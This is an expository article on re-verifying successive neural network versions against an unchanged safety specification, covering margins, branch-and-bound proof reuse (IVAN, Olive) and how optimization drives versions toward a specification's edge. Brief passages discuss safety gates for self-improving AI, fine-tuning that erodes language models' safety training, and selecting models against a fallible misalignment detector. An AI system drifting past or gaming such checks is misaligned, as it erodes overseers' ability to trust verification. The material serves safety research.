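# Re-verifying successive AI model versions against an unchanged safety specification

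## What is checked when a verified model is replaced

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a neural network behaves acceptably on every input in some range, including untested ones. Each proof covers only one network, and developers rarely keep a network for long. They fine-tune it, compress it or retrain it on new data, and the replacement needs its own check. Often the specification stays the same and only the model changes. A version chain is a sequence of models f0, f1, f2 and so on, in which each model replaces the one before and all are checked against the same specification.

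### Networks and specifications

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns another, such as a score for each thing the image might show. In the networks that most verification research covers, the input passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants (the biases) and applies a simple nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Training sets them, and changing them generally gives a different function.

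A specification is a precise statement of which outputs a model may give for which inputs. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses the usual definition, which combines a condition that defines a region X of inputs with a condition that the outputs must meet for every input in X. The output condition is usually a linear inequality, C·Y ≥ 0, where Y is the list of outputs and C is a list of fixed coefficients. For example, a classifier might score each type of road sign and predict the one with the highest score. X could be all the images that differ from one photograph of a stop sign by at most a small amount per pixel. The requirement that stop score at least as high as yield is then score(stop) − score(yield) ≥ 0, so C has a 1 for stop, a −1 for yield and zeros elsewhere. Requiring stop to score at least as high as every other sign takes one such inequality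 per sign.

A specification doesn't refer to a particular set of weights, so the same one can be used for many networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest between verification programs. One of its benchmarks applies ten specifications to 45 small networks for detecting aircraft collisions, each with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. The set of all models that satisfy a specification is called its envelope, and it is normally very large. A check determines whether a model is inside the envelope, but not where inside it.

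### Proofs, failures to prove, and tests

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and tries to determine whether the output condition holds for every input in X. Testing individual inputs cannot prove that it does, because X usually contains infinitely many. As *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains, verifiers instead search for a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output violates the condition. If the verifier can show that no counterexample exists, it has proved that the condition holds throughout X.

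The verifier proves the property, finds a counterexample, or returns "unknown" because it ran out of time or precision. The competition's scoring rules roughly reflect how the field ranks these outcomes. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150 points.

Given enough time, a complete verifier always reaches a proof or a counterexample. This can take a long time, because the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks and no known algorithm solves every case quickly. An incomplete verifier is faster because it works with a simplified network whose possible outputs include all the real ones and some extra. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) gives an example in which the input z to a ReLU lies between −4 and 4. The verifier replaces the ReLU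 curve with a region whose upper edge is the line 0.5z + 2. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the simplified network allows anything up to 2. These errors build up from layer to layer, and by the last layer the computed bound may fall below zero even though the network meets its specification.

These verifiers are therefore usually described as "sound but incomplete", and *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) also uses this description. If the verifier reports a proof, the property holds, but a network may still satisfy the property when the verifier fails to find a proof. Many complete verifiers run an incomplete one inside branch and bound, which splits a hard problem into cases until each is easy enough to settle.

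Statistical tests give a weaker guarantee. The tester draws inputs at random, counts the violations and computes a bound. If 3,000 independent draws produce no violation, then with 95 percent confidence the model violates the specification on fewer than one input in a thousand, because a model with a higher rate would get through all 3,000 draws less than 5 percent of the time. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) gives two reasons for the recent shift toward such methods: they need no access to the inside of the model, and they scale to modern sizes. The second reason is especially important because the networks in the 2026 competition have from about 100 to 138 million parameters, while large language models have billions.

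The bound holds only for inputs drawn the way the tester drew them, so it does not cover an attacker who deliberately searches for the one bad input in a thousand. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) adds that sampling may miss rare events. The 5 percent chance of error also applies to a single test, and the chance of at least one error grows when a developer repeats the test on successive versions. The recorded guarantee, called a certificate, is either a proof or a statistical bound with a stated probability of error.

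### The margin

Behind the verdict lies a number. For a network f, the margin is the smallest value that C·f(x) takes as x ranges over X:

margin(f) = min over x in X of C·f(x)

It measures how far the worst allowed input is from breaking the specification. A positive margin puts the model inside the envelope, a negative one puts it outside, and zero is the edge. (Authors differ on whether a model exactly at zero passes. With the condition C·Y ≥ 0, it does.)

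Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, illustrate their method on a toy network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, whose output must be at least −14. If the lowest output on those inputs is −9 for one version and −13.99 for its replacement, the margin above the limit falls from 5 to 0.01, but a complete verifier returns "verified" for both.

In most runs, the verifier never computes the exact margin. Proving the property requires only the margin's sign, so the verifier raises a lower bound on the margin until that bound passes zero, then stops. If the bound is 0.3 when it stops, the true margin could be 0.3 or 30. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier that can bound the margin from both sides to within a chosen tolerance, which shows that the margin can be computed, at least for the small image classifiers tested.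 This verifier also stops once it has determined the sign, unless the user asks for the exact margin.

A developer cannot track the margin across versions just by comparing the lower bounds from an ordinary verifier, because a bound can fall when the approximation gets looser even if the margin itself rises. The margin also depends on the scale of the outputs, so multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten makes it ten times larger without changing any prediction. Margins can be compared between versions only if the outputs have a fixed meaning, such as a steering angle or a dose, or are normalized first.

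When a version's margin is very close to zero, even the verdict can vary, because computers do arithmetic with limited precision and two programs running the same network can produce slightly different outputs. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that counterexamples very near the boundary may count as valid or not depending on such details. Since 2026 the competition has had a separate category for counterexamples that meet the output constraints only to within 0.0001. They earn full points, but the organizers do not use them to penalize another tool that proved the property. A version whose margin is smaller than 0.0001 may pass on one machine and fail on another.

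### Why an old proof does not carry over

Models change for routine reasons. Ugare and colleagues list fine-tuning, repair of known errors, transfer to a new task, and approximations such as pruning, which removes weights, and quantization, which stores them with fewer bits. Even quantization can change a model's decisions, though it isn't intended to change behaviour. In the experiments of *ProCerDCL* (2026), simulated 8-bit quantization changed the model's prediction on 2 of 400 unperturbed test inputs.

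In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan consider a network that steers a one-tenth-scale vehicle by picking a waypoint from a camera image. They describe how an earlier safety result can stop applying when engineers fine-tune the parameters or when the vehicle meets situations outside the original input region. Enlarging the region to include those situations changes the specification. Fine-tuning leaves the specification unchanged, but the old proof still no longer applies.

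A proof about a network consists largely of numerical bounds computed from its weights. For example, because one neuron stays between −4 and 4, a later one stays below 7, and so on to the output. Changing the first layer's weights therefore affects every later bound. The certificate for f0 remains true, but it does not cover the new model.

Sometimes simple arithmetic rescues the old result. If an update never changes C·f(x) by more than some amount δ anywhere in X, then

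margin(f1) ≥ margin(f0) − δ

and f1 is safe whenever δ is no larger than the old margin. Using this takes two numbers, the old margin and a proven bound on the change, and a yes/no verdict supplies neither. The inequality also guarantees less for f1 than the developer knew about f0, so the next update starts with less room to spare, unless someone measures the margin afresh.

### The software precedent

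Engineers faced the same problem earlier with ordinary programs, which also change constantly. Strichman and Godlin, in *Regression Verification*, observed that programmers of industrial software seldom write formal specifications beyond simple assertions. They proposed using the previous version as the specification and proving that the new program computes the same thing. No algorithm can do this for every pair of programs. Godlin and Strichman, in *Regression verification*, still expected it to be easier in practice than proving a program correct, because nobody has to specify what the program should do, the task divides naturally into parts, and most of the facts needed to reason about loops and recursion come from the similarity of the two versions.

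Felsing, Grebing and colleagues (2014), in *Automating Regression Verification*, show how this works on two functions that add the whole numbers from 1 to n. The old one, g1(n), calls itself on n − 1 and adds n to the result. The optimized one, g2(n, s), carries a running total s. Instead of deriving the formula n(n+1)/2 for each and comparing them, a prover can take the easier route of showing that g1(n) + s = g2(n, s) at every step. An automatic solver found this relation in about three seconds. The effort depends mainly on how much the versions differ, and much less on program size. The same approach can also prove that two versions agree only on certain inputs, or that they differ in a precisely stated way.

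Beyer, Löwe and colleagues (2013), in *Reusing Precisions for Efficient Regression Verification*, kept the specification fixed and reused verification work across 1,119 revisions of 59 Linux device drivers. Their verifier finds which facts it must track to prove each program correct. They saved that list and gave it to the verifier at the next revision. In one driver, a revision that only fixed typos took 9.8 seconds to check from scratch and 3.5 seconds with the saved list. Results for the same driver also changed between revisions, which is a good reason to re-check every revision. A rule about locking and unlocking failed in revisions 3 to 7, held in revision 8 after a bug fix, failed again in revisions 9 to 11, and held in revision 12. O'Hearn (2018), in *Continuous Reasoning*, described industrial successes with formal reasoning applied to a codebase as it changes.

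Researchers have applied both strategies to neural networks. Incremental verification checks a new version faster by reusing what the verifier computed for the old one. Differential verification compares two versions directly and proves a bound on how much their outputs differ over a set of inputs. A software edit usually changes a small part of a large program, so a verifier can skip the rest. But Ugare and colleagues point out that most network updates perturb the weights across one or many layers, and quantization may round nearly all of them. Reuse is instead expected to help because the two networks should behave alike on most inputs, though Das and colleagues found settings in which reusing partial proofs between related queries made the verifier slower.

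Another difference, which matters more for long version chains, is that successive versions of a network can all satisfy the output condition and still get closer to violating it. The condition is an inequality between real numbers, so the margin can shrink with each version. A driver's locking rule has no such margin, because the driver either releases its lock or does not.

### Guarantees for one system at a time

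*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most ambitious programme for applying these ideas. It proposes that AI systems come with a quantitative guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, so the specification can refer to outcomes such as injury as well as to outputs. Verifiers are graded from level 0, no quantitative guarantee, through various kinds of testing to level 9, a sound bound on the probability of failure, and level 10, where humans can also read the proof. The scheme deliberately does not depend on how the AI system was produced. It therefore applies widely, but each guarantee covers one finished system and takes no account of its predecessors. The proposal also asks that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely,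 so that the pressure to optimize can end there. In a version chain, other pressures to optimize may well continue, since developers go on training for speed or accuracy and the specification does not rank the models inside the envelope. For the most capable systems, the programme is still largely an aspiration. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas and Nowroozi, 2026) reviewed work published from 2022 to 2026 and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for the whole plan of an agent built on a language model.

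A requirement on two or more versions together, such as a limit on total change since f0, would make the earlier versions part of the check again. The competition's standard specification language could not express properties involving several networks until the version released in 2026. A developer with a version chain therefore needs to find out how to re-check each new model without repeating all the work of the first proof, and what a sequence of passed checks does and does not guarantee about the chain.

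## A worked example: eleven versions that all pass while the margin falls to zero

A controller with a single weight, w, is enough to show how a chain of versions can reach the edge of its envelope without failing a check. The controller takes an input x between 0 and 1, such as how far a driver presses a pedal, and outputs a speed w·x. The specification requires the speed to be at most 100 for every x in that range. The highest speed is w, at x = 1, so the margin is 100 − w.

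Version 0 has w = 80, and each update adds 2. Version t therefore has w = 80 + 2t and a margin of 20 − 2t.

| Version | w | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | pass |
| 1 | 82 | 18 | pass |
| 5 | 90 | 10 | pass |
| 9 | 98 | 2 | pass |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | pass |
| 11 | 102 | −2 | fail |

The verifier rejects version 11 because x = 1 gives a speed of 102, and any x above about 0.98 is also a counterexample. No version that breaks the specification passes, so the check works as intended.

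### What the verdicts leave out

Each verdict depends only on the current version's w. The version passes if w is at most 100 and fails otherwise. Three other chains of eleven versions would also produce eleven passes: one where w stays at 80, one where it falls from 100 to 80, and one where it varies randomly between 60 and 100. Nobody could tell these chains from the original by their verdicts. The trend would first show in the verdicts when version 11 failed, after the margin had already fallen to zero.

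Some developers keep records of this kind. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes software, built in six stages, for running self-improving AI agents. At each release, its developers re-ran the same checkers and recorded whether the original action-safety rules still held without modification. This guards against someone quietly loosening the rules. But if a rule has a numerical margin, "still holds" is correct whether the margin is large or nearly zero.

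More accurate checks would not stop the margin from shrinking. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) sets two conditions for a gate that decides which updates a self-improving system may adopt: the expected number of unsafe updates it accepts must stay finite, and it must never stop accepting improvements. Scrivens proves that a gate built on an error-prone classifier cannot meet both conditions under fairly broad assumptions, while a sound verifier can, because it never accepts an unsafe update. Neither condition involves the margin, so a gate could meet both and still let the controller go from 80 to 100.

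The fixed limit at least stops the margin from falling below zero. In bio-creep, a related problem in medical approvals, each new treatment is compared with the last approved one, so the standard itself can fall.

### When to expect movement toward the edge

The example assumes its own drift, since every update adds 2. Whether a real chain drifts depends on what drives the updates.

Suppose the developers want the controller to cover as much distance as possible. Distance rises with w, so the best allowed controller has w = 100 and no margin. If they want to save fuel instead, and fuel economy is best at w = 70, updates will lower w and the margin will grow from 20 to 30. If the optimum is at w = 90, updates will raise w until the margin has shrunk to 10.

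The same reasoning works for larger models if small parameter changes cause only small changes in the margin. When a model has a positive margin, every model close enough to it also passes. If one of those neighbours did better on the developers' goal, the first model would not be the best allowed. So the best allowed model either has zero margin or would be a local optimum of the goal even without the specification. This derivation applies to any goal.

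A stronger result exists for reinforcement learning, which trains a decision-making program, called a policy, by trial and error to earn reward. In the constrained version, each episode also has a cost, such as the number of collisions, and the average cost must not exceed a limit. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if every policy with the highest possible reward breaks the limit, every policy that earns the most reward within the limit has an average cost exactly equal to it.

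The proof works by mixing policies. Suppose the limit is 25 and the proposed best allowed policy has a cost of 15. Some other policy earns more reward and has a cost of, say, 65. A mixture that behaves like the first policy 80 percent of the time and like the second 20 percent has an average cost of 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 65 = 25. The mixture is within the limit and earns more reward than the first policy, so the first policy was not the best. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) earlier proved a similar result in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* for problems they call "tempting", in which some unsafe policy earns more reward than any safe one.

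These theorems locate the best policy, but training may never find it, because the neural network may be unable to represent the mixture or training may stop early. Fan and colleagues also show that a small step toward the limit raises the reward only if reward and cost increase in similar directions in parameter space. In the one-weight controller, reward and cost always increase in the same direction if the goal is distance.

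Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, measured the effect of directed updates on a 240-parameter controller steering a simulated robot around three obstacles. Scrivens used the controller's margin to compute a radius within which any change to the parameters would be safe, then improved the controller step by step inside that region. After 200 accepted steps, performance had risen by about 3 percent and the controller had travelled 95 percent of the radius. The 95 percent figure is a distance between parameters, and the margin itself may have fallen by much less.

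**Undirected updates.** If each update adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability, w has no tendency to rise. After ten updates it is typically about 6 away from 80, and version 11 fails only if all eleven updates go up, which has a probability of 1 in 2,048. Random changes are riskier when there are many parameters. When Scrivens made random changes to a safe 240-parameter controller, only about 19 percent of the resulting controllers were still safe. Geometry may be part of the reason. In a 240-dimensional ball, 91 percent of the volume lies within 1 percent of the radius from the surface, so a chain of versions that wandered evenly through a ball-shaped envelope would spend most of its time near the edge, even without a tendency to move outward. Whether real envelopes resemble balls is conjecture.

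**Unrelated goals.** A goal that has nothing to do with speed, such as a smoother display, need not change w at all. In a large network, though, the same parameters serve many purposes, so it is hard to know in advance that a goal is unrelated. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) examines language models that lose some of their safety training when developers fine-tune them on harmless tasks such as maths tutoring. It proposes that the updates may at first avoid the parameter directions that matter for safety, but the curvature of the training objective later turns them towards those directions. Under its assumptions, the loss of safety grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time multiplies the loss by sixteen. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that safety also collapsed when the fine-tuning data contained no examples that directly opposed it.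 Neither paper measured a proven margin, but both make it hard to assume that a harmless goal leaves the margin unchanged.

When a candidate fails, developers usually train another and check again. Suppose a developer aims past the limit and gets candidates with values of w spread evenly between 96 and 116. One candidate in five passes, so the developer needs five attempts on average, and the version that passes has an average margin of only 2. If the candidates were spread around 80, nearly all would pass and retrying would change little. Selection therefore matters most when training already produces candidates near or past the limit.

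Retrying creates another problem when the test is fallible. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* argues that rejecting and retrying is safer than using the test as a training signal, because the developer selects models that happen to pass instead of teaching models to pass. How much this helps depends on the test. If 1 percent of candidates are good and good ones are twice as likely to pass as bad ones, a model that passes has only about a 2 percent chance of being good. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) adds that keeping the test tasks secret doesn't by itself remove this kind of selection. Under its bound for repeated rounds, if eleven statistical certificates each have a 5 percent chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 55 percent.

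### Where constrained training ends up

Constrained reinforcement learning offers the most direct evidence on whether optimization uses up a safety allowance. The experiment closest to the speed controller is in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), which trained six simulated robots to move as fast as they could under a speed limit, set at half the speed each robot reached without one. In 18 of the 24 combinations of robot and training method, the final speed was within 5 percent of the limit. For a four-legged robot with a limit of 103.12, the four methods ended at 98.8, 100.3, 102.8 and 107.8. A fixed check would have rejected the last of these for exceeding the limit.

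A larger comparison supports the same conclusion. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports results on 22 tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, with a cost limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian, a widely used method, ended with an average cost between 20 and 30 on 18 of them. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of camera-based tasks, varied the limit itself. The cost under PPO-Lagrangian closely followed whatever limit the researchers set, and tighter limits gave lower rewards. Varying the limit provides better evidence than testing a single one because it shows that the limit determines where the cost ends up.

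But part of the effect comes from the training method. PPO-Lagrangian subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward, raising the penalty when the cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. The cost therefore tends to rise back to the limit if a higher cost brings more reward. Researchers also select for costs near the limit. *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) counts a solution as better the closer its cost is to the limit.

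Other methods settle well below the limit, as two existing ones did in the experiment by Fan and colleagues. The new method in that experiment, which deliberately moves toward the limit, earned more reward. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* proposes a method that penalizes individual episodes that go over the budget, instead of only the average. On the four-legged robot, it earned about as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian (3,290 against 3,167) with an average cost of 0.9 instead of 27.9. A larger budget made little difference to the reward in most of the speed-limit tasks, but much more in navigation tasks. In one navigation task, raising the budget from 0 to 25 increased the reward from 1.0 to 10.2 and the cost from 2.8 to 15.4. The incentive to approach the limit therefore varies a great deal between tasks, even when the limit is the same.

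A low cost doesn't always mean a wide safety margin either. In the Safety Gymnasium speed tasks, the cost is the number of time steps on which the robot exceeds a speed threshold. A robot that always runs just below the threshold therefore has a cost of zero, even though a slight increase in speed would put it over.

Averages can also hide severe episodes, so a policy can meet a specification about averages while falling far outside one about every episode. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) retested trained policies on 100 new episodes each. On one navigation task, four of the five methods had average costs of 47 to 55, about twice the limit of 25. The fifth met the limit with an average of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

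These experiments each follow a single training run. Extending the result to chains of versions, where people decide what to release and train next, is a conjecture. It is most plausible when each version starts from the previous one and developers keep training it for the same goal, against the same limit.

### The case that the edge is as safe as the middle

Even if the margin does fall to zero, it isn't obvious that anything has gone wrong. If the specification is correct and complete, a speed of 100 is safe, so version 10 is as safe as version 0 and gets people to their destination sooner. The specification allowed the developers to use the margin, and they did. Anyone who thinks 100 is too fast should argue for a lower limit, which would apply equally to every version.

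This reply also accounts for uncertainty by putting the allowance for it in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues define a safety guarantee relative to a world model, and ask that the model cover all future effects relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible. On this view, engineers who think their limit could be 3 percent too high should set it at 97, and the chain would then stop at version 8. Adding a further margin would count the same uncertainty twice.

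I think the logic is sound, but it depends on three assumptions, and each matters more as the margin shrinks.

The first is an accurate world model. Suppose the engineers did not know about the 3 percent error, and the highest safe speed is really 97. Version 0 has 17 to spare. Version 10 exceeds the safe speed whenever x is above 0.97, and version 9 exceeds it when x is above about 0.99. Version t stays safe as long as the true limit is no more than 20 − 2t below the written one. Each update reduces this tolerance by 2, but the verdict stays the same.

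Liu and colleagues found a much larger effect in a trained policy. A simulated car earned reward for driving fast and incurred a cost when it exceeded a speed threshold or left its track. With accurate observations, its average cost was 0.16. When the researchers made small changes to the observations, chosen to do the most harm, the cost rose to 184. Reward also rose by about 11 percent, which suggests the car had been driving close to the speed threshold and now exceeded it. Ordinary sensor noise would probably do less damage than a deliberate attack. A policy trained to withstand the attack kept its cost at almost zero but earned about 10 percent less reward under normal conditions.

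The reply also assumes that the specification leaves nothing out. Suppose nobody wrote down a requirement on braking distance, which grows with the square of speed. At full speed, version 10 needs about 56 percent more distance to brake than version 0. Version 0 may have met the unwritten requirement only because it was slow. Optimizing toward one limit can remove such accidental protection, and a check against the written specification cannot detect the loss.

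Finally, the verifier has to be sound. If a bug makes it underestimate the top speed by 1 percent, it will wrongly pass any w between 100 and about 101. The bug has no effect while versions stay near 80, but if developers work close to the limit and retry until something passes, they are likely to end up with a version that passes only because of the bug.

### The reserve that an imprecise verifier leaves

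An incomplete verifier can make the opposite kind of error and fail to prove a true property. Near the limit, this creates an unplanned reserve. Suppose a verifier overestimates the controller's top speed by 5 percent. It can then prove the specification only when 1.05w is at most 100, which means w is at most about 95.2. Version 7, with w = 94, passes. For version 8, with w = 96, the verifier returns "unknown", so a developer who releases only proven versions has to stop at version 7, with a margin of 6.

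If the developer later switches to a verifier that overestimates by only 1 percent, versions 8 and 9 pass as well. A complete verifier also passes version 10. The written limit is 100 throughout, but the highest speed that can pass the check rises from about 95 to 100.

Scrivens's measurements suggest how large such reserves can be. For a controller with 17,408 parameters, the provable bound on how strongly its behaviour could respond to parameter changes was more than 700 times the measured estimate, so the region that could be certified was smaller by about the same factor. In other experiments, checking groups of parameters separately instead of the whole network at once enlarged the safe radius by up to 37 times. These figures concern distances between parameters, so they don't translate directly into units of margin, but they show that a better proof method can greatly widen the range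 of updates that pass under the same specification. A more precise verifier therefore also removes any protection that unplanned reserve gave against a wrong limit or a missing requirement.

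## Reusing the previous version's proof: IVAN and its successors

Checking the one-weight controller takes a single multiplication, but checking one property of a network with thousands of ReLUs can take minutes, and the check has to run again after every update. Most incremental verification methods build on branch and bound, so what they can reuse depends on what a branch-and-bound run produces.

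### Branch and bound

Branch and bound alternates between bounding and branching. In the bounding step, a program called the analyzer uses a simplified network to compute a lower bound on C·f(x) over all inputs in X. If the bound is zero or higher, the property holds and the verifier stops. If the bound is negative, the analyzer also produces a point where the simplified network breaks the specification, and the verifier checks whether the real network breaks it there too. If it does, the point is a counterexample. Otherwise, the bound was too loose, and the verifier goes on to the branching step.

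To branch, the verifier picks a ReLU whose input z could have either sign and divides the problem into a case with z ≥ 0 and a case with z < 0. The ReLU's output is exactly z in the first case and zero in the second, so the analyzer no longer needs to approximate it. The analyzer then bounds each case, and the verifier splits again any case whose bound is still negative.

Suppose two ReLUs, a and b, receive the same input z, which lies between −4 and 4, and the network's output is 1 + 2a − b. The two ReLUs are always equal, so the true output is 1 + a, which is never below 1. The simplified network treats them separately, so at z = 0 it allows a = 0 and b = 2. This gives a bound of 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, which is too low to prove the property. Splitting on b creates two cases. If z ≥ 0, both ReLUs equal z and the output is 1 + z. If z < 0, both are zero and the output is 1. The bound is 1 in each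 case, so the property is proved with three calls to the analyzer, one before the split and one for each case.

Splitting every ReLU would make the analysis exact, but each split can double the number of cases, and 300 ReLUs have about 10^90 combinations. The verifier therefore uses a rule of thumb, called a branching heuristic, to pick the split likely to help most. Some verifiers halve the input region instead, which works for the five inputs of an aircraft collision-avoidance network but becomes very slow for an image with hundreds of pixels.

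### The tree that IVAN saves

The splits form a tree. Its root is the original problem, its internal nodes are cases the analyzer could not settle, and its leaves are cases it could. An ordinary verifier discards the tree once it reaches a verdict. IVAN, a tool built by Ugare and colleagues, saves the tree as a "specification tree", along with the bound the analyzer computed at each node.

In their toy network, which has four ReLUs, the output o1 must satisfy o1 + 14 ≥ 0. The analyzer's first lower bound on o1 + 14 is −7. The network meets the requirement, so the analyzer's simplification has introduced an error of at least 7. After four splits, the tree has nine nodes, five of them leaves. The analyzer has run nine times, once per node, and has proved the property at every leaf.

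An update then changes some of the weights. A verifier that starts from scratch builds a tree of the same shape and again makes nine calls. IVAN can reduce the number of calls in three ways.

IVAN starts at the five leaves of the old tree. It skips the four internal nodes because the analyzer couldn't verify them last time and probably still can't. The analyzer verifies all five leaves in five calls, with no new splits.

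**Reordering.** IVAN also uses the old tree to estimate how useful each split was. It scores a split by how much it raised the bound, using whichever of the two resulting cases improved less. It then averages these scores for each ReLU and combines them with the branching heuristic's scores. In the example, splitting the verifier's first ReLU helped least, so IVAN moves that ReLU to the end of the order. Starting again from the root with the new order takes five calls and two splits.

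Reuse conflicts with reordering because a saved tree already has its splits in the old order. IVAN therefore prunes the splits that helped least. In the example, removing the root split leaves two subtrees. IVAN keeps the one whose bound was closer to the root's and discards the other. The remaining tree has three leaves, and all three pass for the updated network, so the full method needs three analyzer calls instead of nine.

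### Why the old cases cover the new network

Cases drawn up for an old network can safely be used to check a new one with the same arrangement of ReLUs, even after the tree of cases has been pruned. Whatever the weights are, the input to a given ReLU is either at least zero or below zero, so the two cases together cover every input in X. Changing the weights can only move an input from one case to the other. The same holds for every later split, so a property is true for the whole of X exactly when it is true at every leaf. This also applies to the pruned tree, because it divides X into fewer cases but still covers all of it.

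IVAN reuses only the previous proof's division into cases. The analyzer computes a new bound for each leaf from the new weights, and if a leaf fails, the verifier keeps splitting from there. A badly chosen tree can therefore slow verification without making the proof false. Ugare and colleagues prove that any property IVAN verifies is true and that IVAN eventually verifies every true property.

Another theorem gives conditions under which the old tree is certain to be enough. It covers updates to the last layer only. Let LB be the lowest bound at the leaves, ‖C‖ the length of the list of coefficients in the specification, and η the greatest length that the analyzer allows for the list of numbers entering the last layer. Let δ be the size of the weight change, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The old tree settles the new network without any further splits if

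δ ≤ |LB| / (‖C‖ · η)

The theorem holds because a weight change of size δ can move C·f(x) by at most δ · ‖C‖ · η. If that is no more than the lowest leaf bound, LB, no leaf that passed can now fail. For example, if ‖C‖ is 1 and η is 10, the theorem covers any last-layer change of size up to 0.05 when LB is 0.5, but only up to 0.005 when LB is 0.05. Larger updates may still pass with the old tree, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

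### Speedups in 2023

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on networks with 300 to 9,508 neurons, whose weights they had rounded to 16 or 8 bits. Most of the networks classified images of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or small colour photographs (CIFAR10), and the property was that small changes to an image's pixels must not change its class. IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as a similar verifier that started from scratch on the image networks, and 3.8 times as fast on the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks.

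The gains were largest for hard problems. One took 75.5 seconds from scratch and 1.7 seconds with IVAN, a 43-fold speedup, because pruning had cut a tree of 345 nodes to 28. Easy problems sometimes took slightly longer, since handling the saved tree takes time, but they added little to the total.

The researchers also randomly changed every weight by 2, 5 or 10 percent. They note that even a 2 percent change to every weight alters a network more than quantization, pruning or fine-tuning usually does. The table shows IVAN's speedup over the verifier that started from scratch. Values below 1 mean that IVAN was slower.

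| Network | 16-bit rounding | 8-bit rounding | Random 2% | Random 5% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR10, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR10, wide | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR10, deep | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

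The advantage mostly shrinks as the update grows, and a 10 percent change cancels or reverses it on every network but one, where a 5 percent gain remains. In a long version chain, it is therefore probably better to save a new tree at each version than to keep reusing the tree for f0. The saved tree also becomes unusable whenever developers change the architecture, because its splits refer to particular ReLUs.

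### Looking for failures first

*Improved Incremental Verification for Neural Networks* (2024) applies IVAN's approach to networks changed by quantization or repair. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) saves the leaves in the same way but uses them for a series of related questions about one network.

The best-tested successor is Olive, which is designed to find violations sooner (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*). A single counterexample ends the search, so if the new network is unsafe, it helps to first check the leaves most likely to contain a violation. The order hardly matters for a proof, which requires checking every leaf. Olive ranks the old tree's nodes by how deep they are and how low their stored bound is. Deeper nodes involve less approximation, so an apparent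 violation there is more likely to be real. A low bound suggests that the old network was already close to breaking the specification in the case that node covers.

In a small example on a companion page, *Network and specification*, a verifier that starts from scratch needs six analyzer calls to find the counterexample, and IVAN needs three. Olive starts with the leaf that has the lowest stored bound, 0.5, and finds it on the first call. A greedy version of Olive always follows this ranking by stored bound, while a more balanced version sometimes tries lower-ranked leaves in case the update has made the old tree a poor guide.

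Zhang and colleagues made 15 altered versions of five networks by pruning and quantization, which gave 1,445 verification problems. Olive was clearly faster than IVAN on problems that had a counterexample and about equally fast on those that did not. In a chain like the controller's, Olive would therefore offer little over IVAN for the ten updates that pass, but it would have an advantage at version 11.

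Part of this gain does not depend on having an earlier version. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar ranking on single networks, with bounds computed during the same run. It reports speedups of up to 25 times on MNIST and 80 times on CIFAR10 over existing verifiers. These are the best individual results, so they can't be compared directly with IVAN's averages, but they show that a verifier starting from scratch can also become much faster.

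### Reusing bounds layer by layer

Before IVAN, Cheng and Yan had reused a different part of the old proof. Many verifiers work forward through a network and compute, for each layer, a set that contains every value the layer can produce. The network is safe if the last set contains only allowed outputs. After fine-tuning, the verifier can check whether each new layer still maps the old set before it into the old set after it. If every layer does, the new network is also safe.

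These checks each involve a single layer, so they are much smaller than the original problem and can run in parallel. If one fails, the verifier can enlarge the set at that layer and carry the larger set forward until it fits inside one of the old sets again. In the worst case it never fits, and the whole network needs a new proof.

Another method reuses a simplified network whose possible outputs include all those of the original. If the verifier can show that they also include all those of the fine-tuned network, the old safety result applies to that network too.

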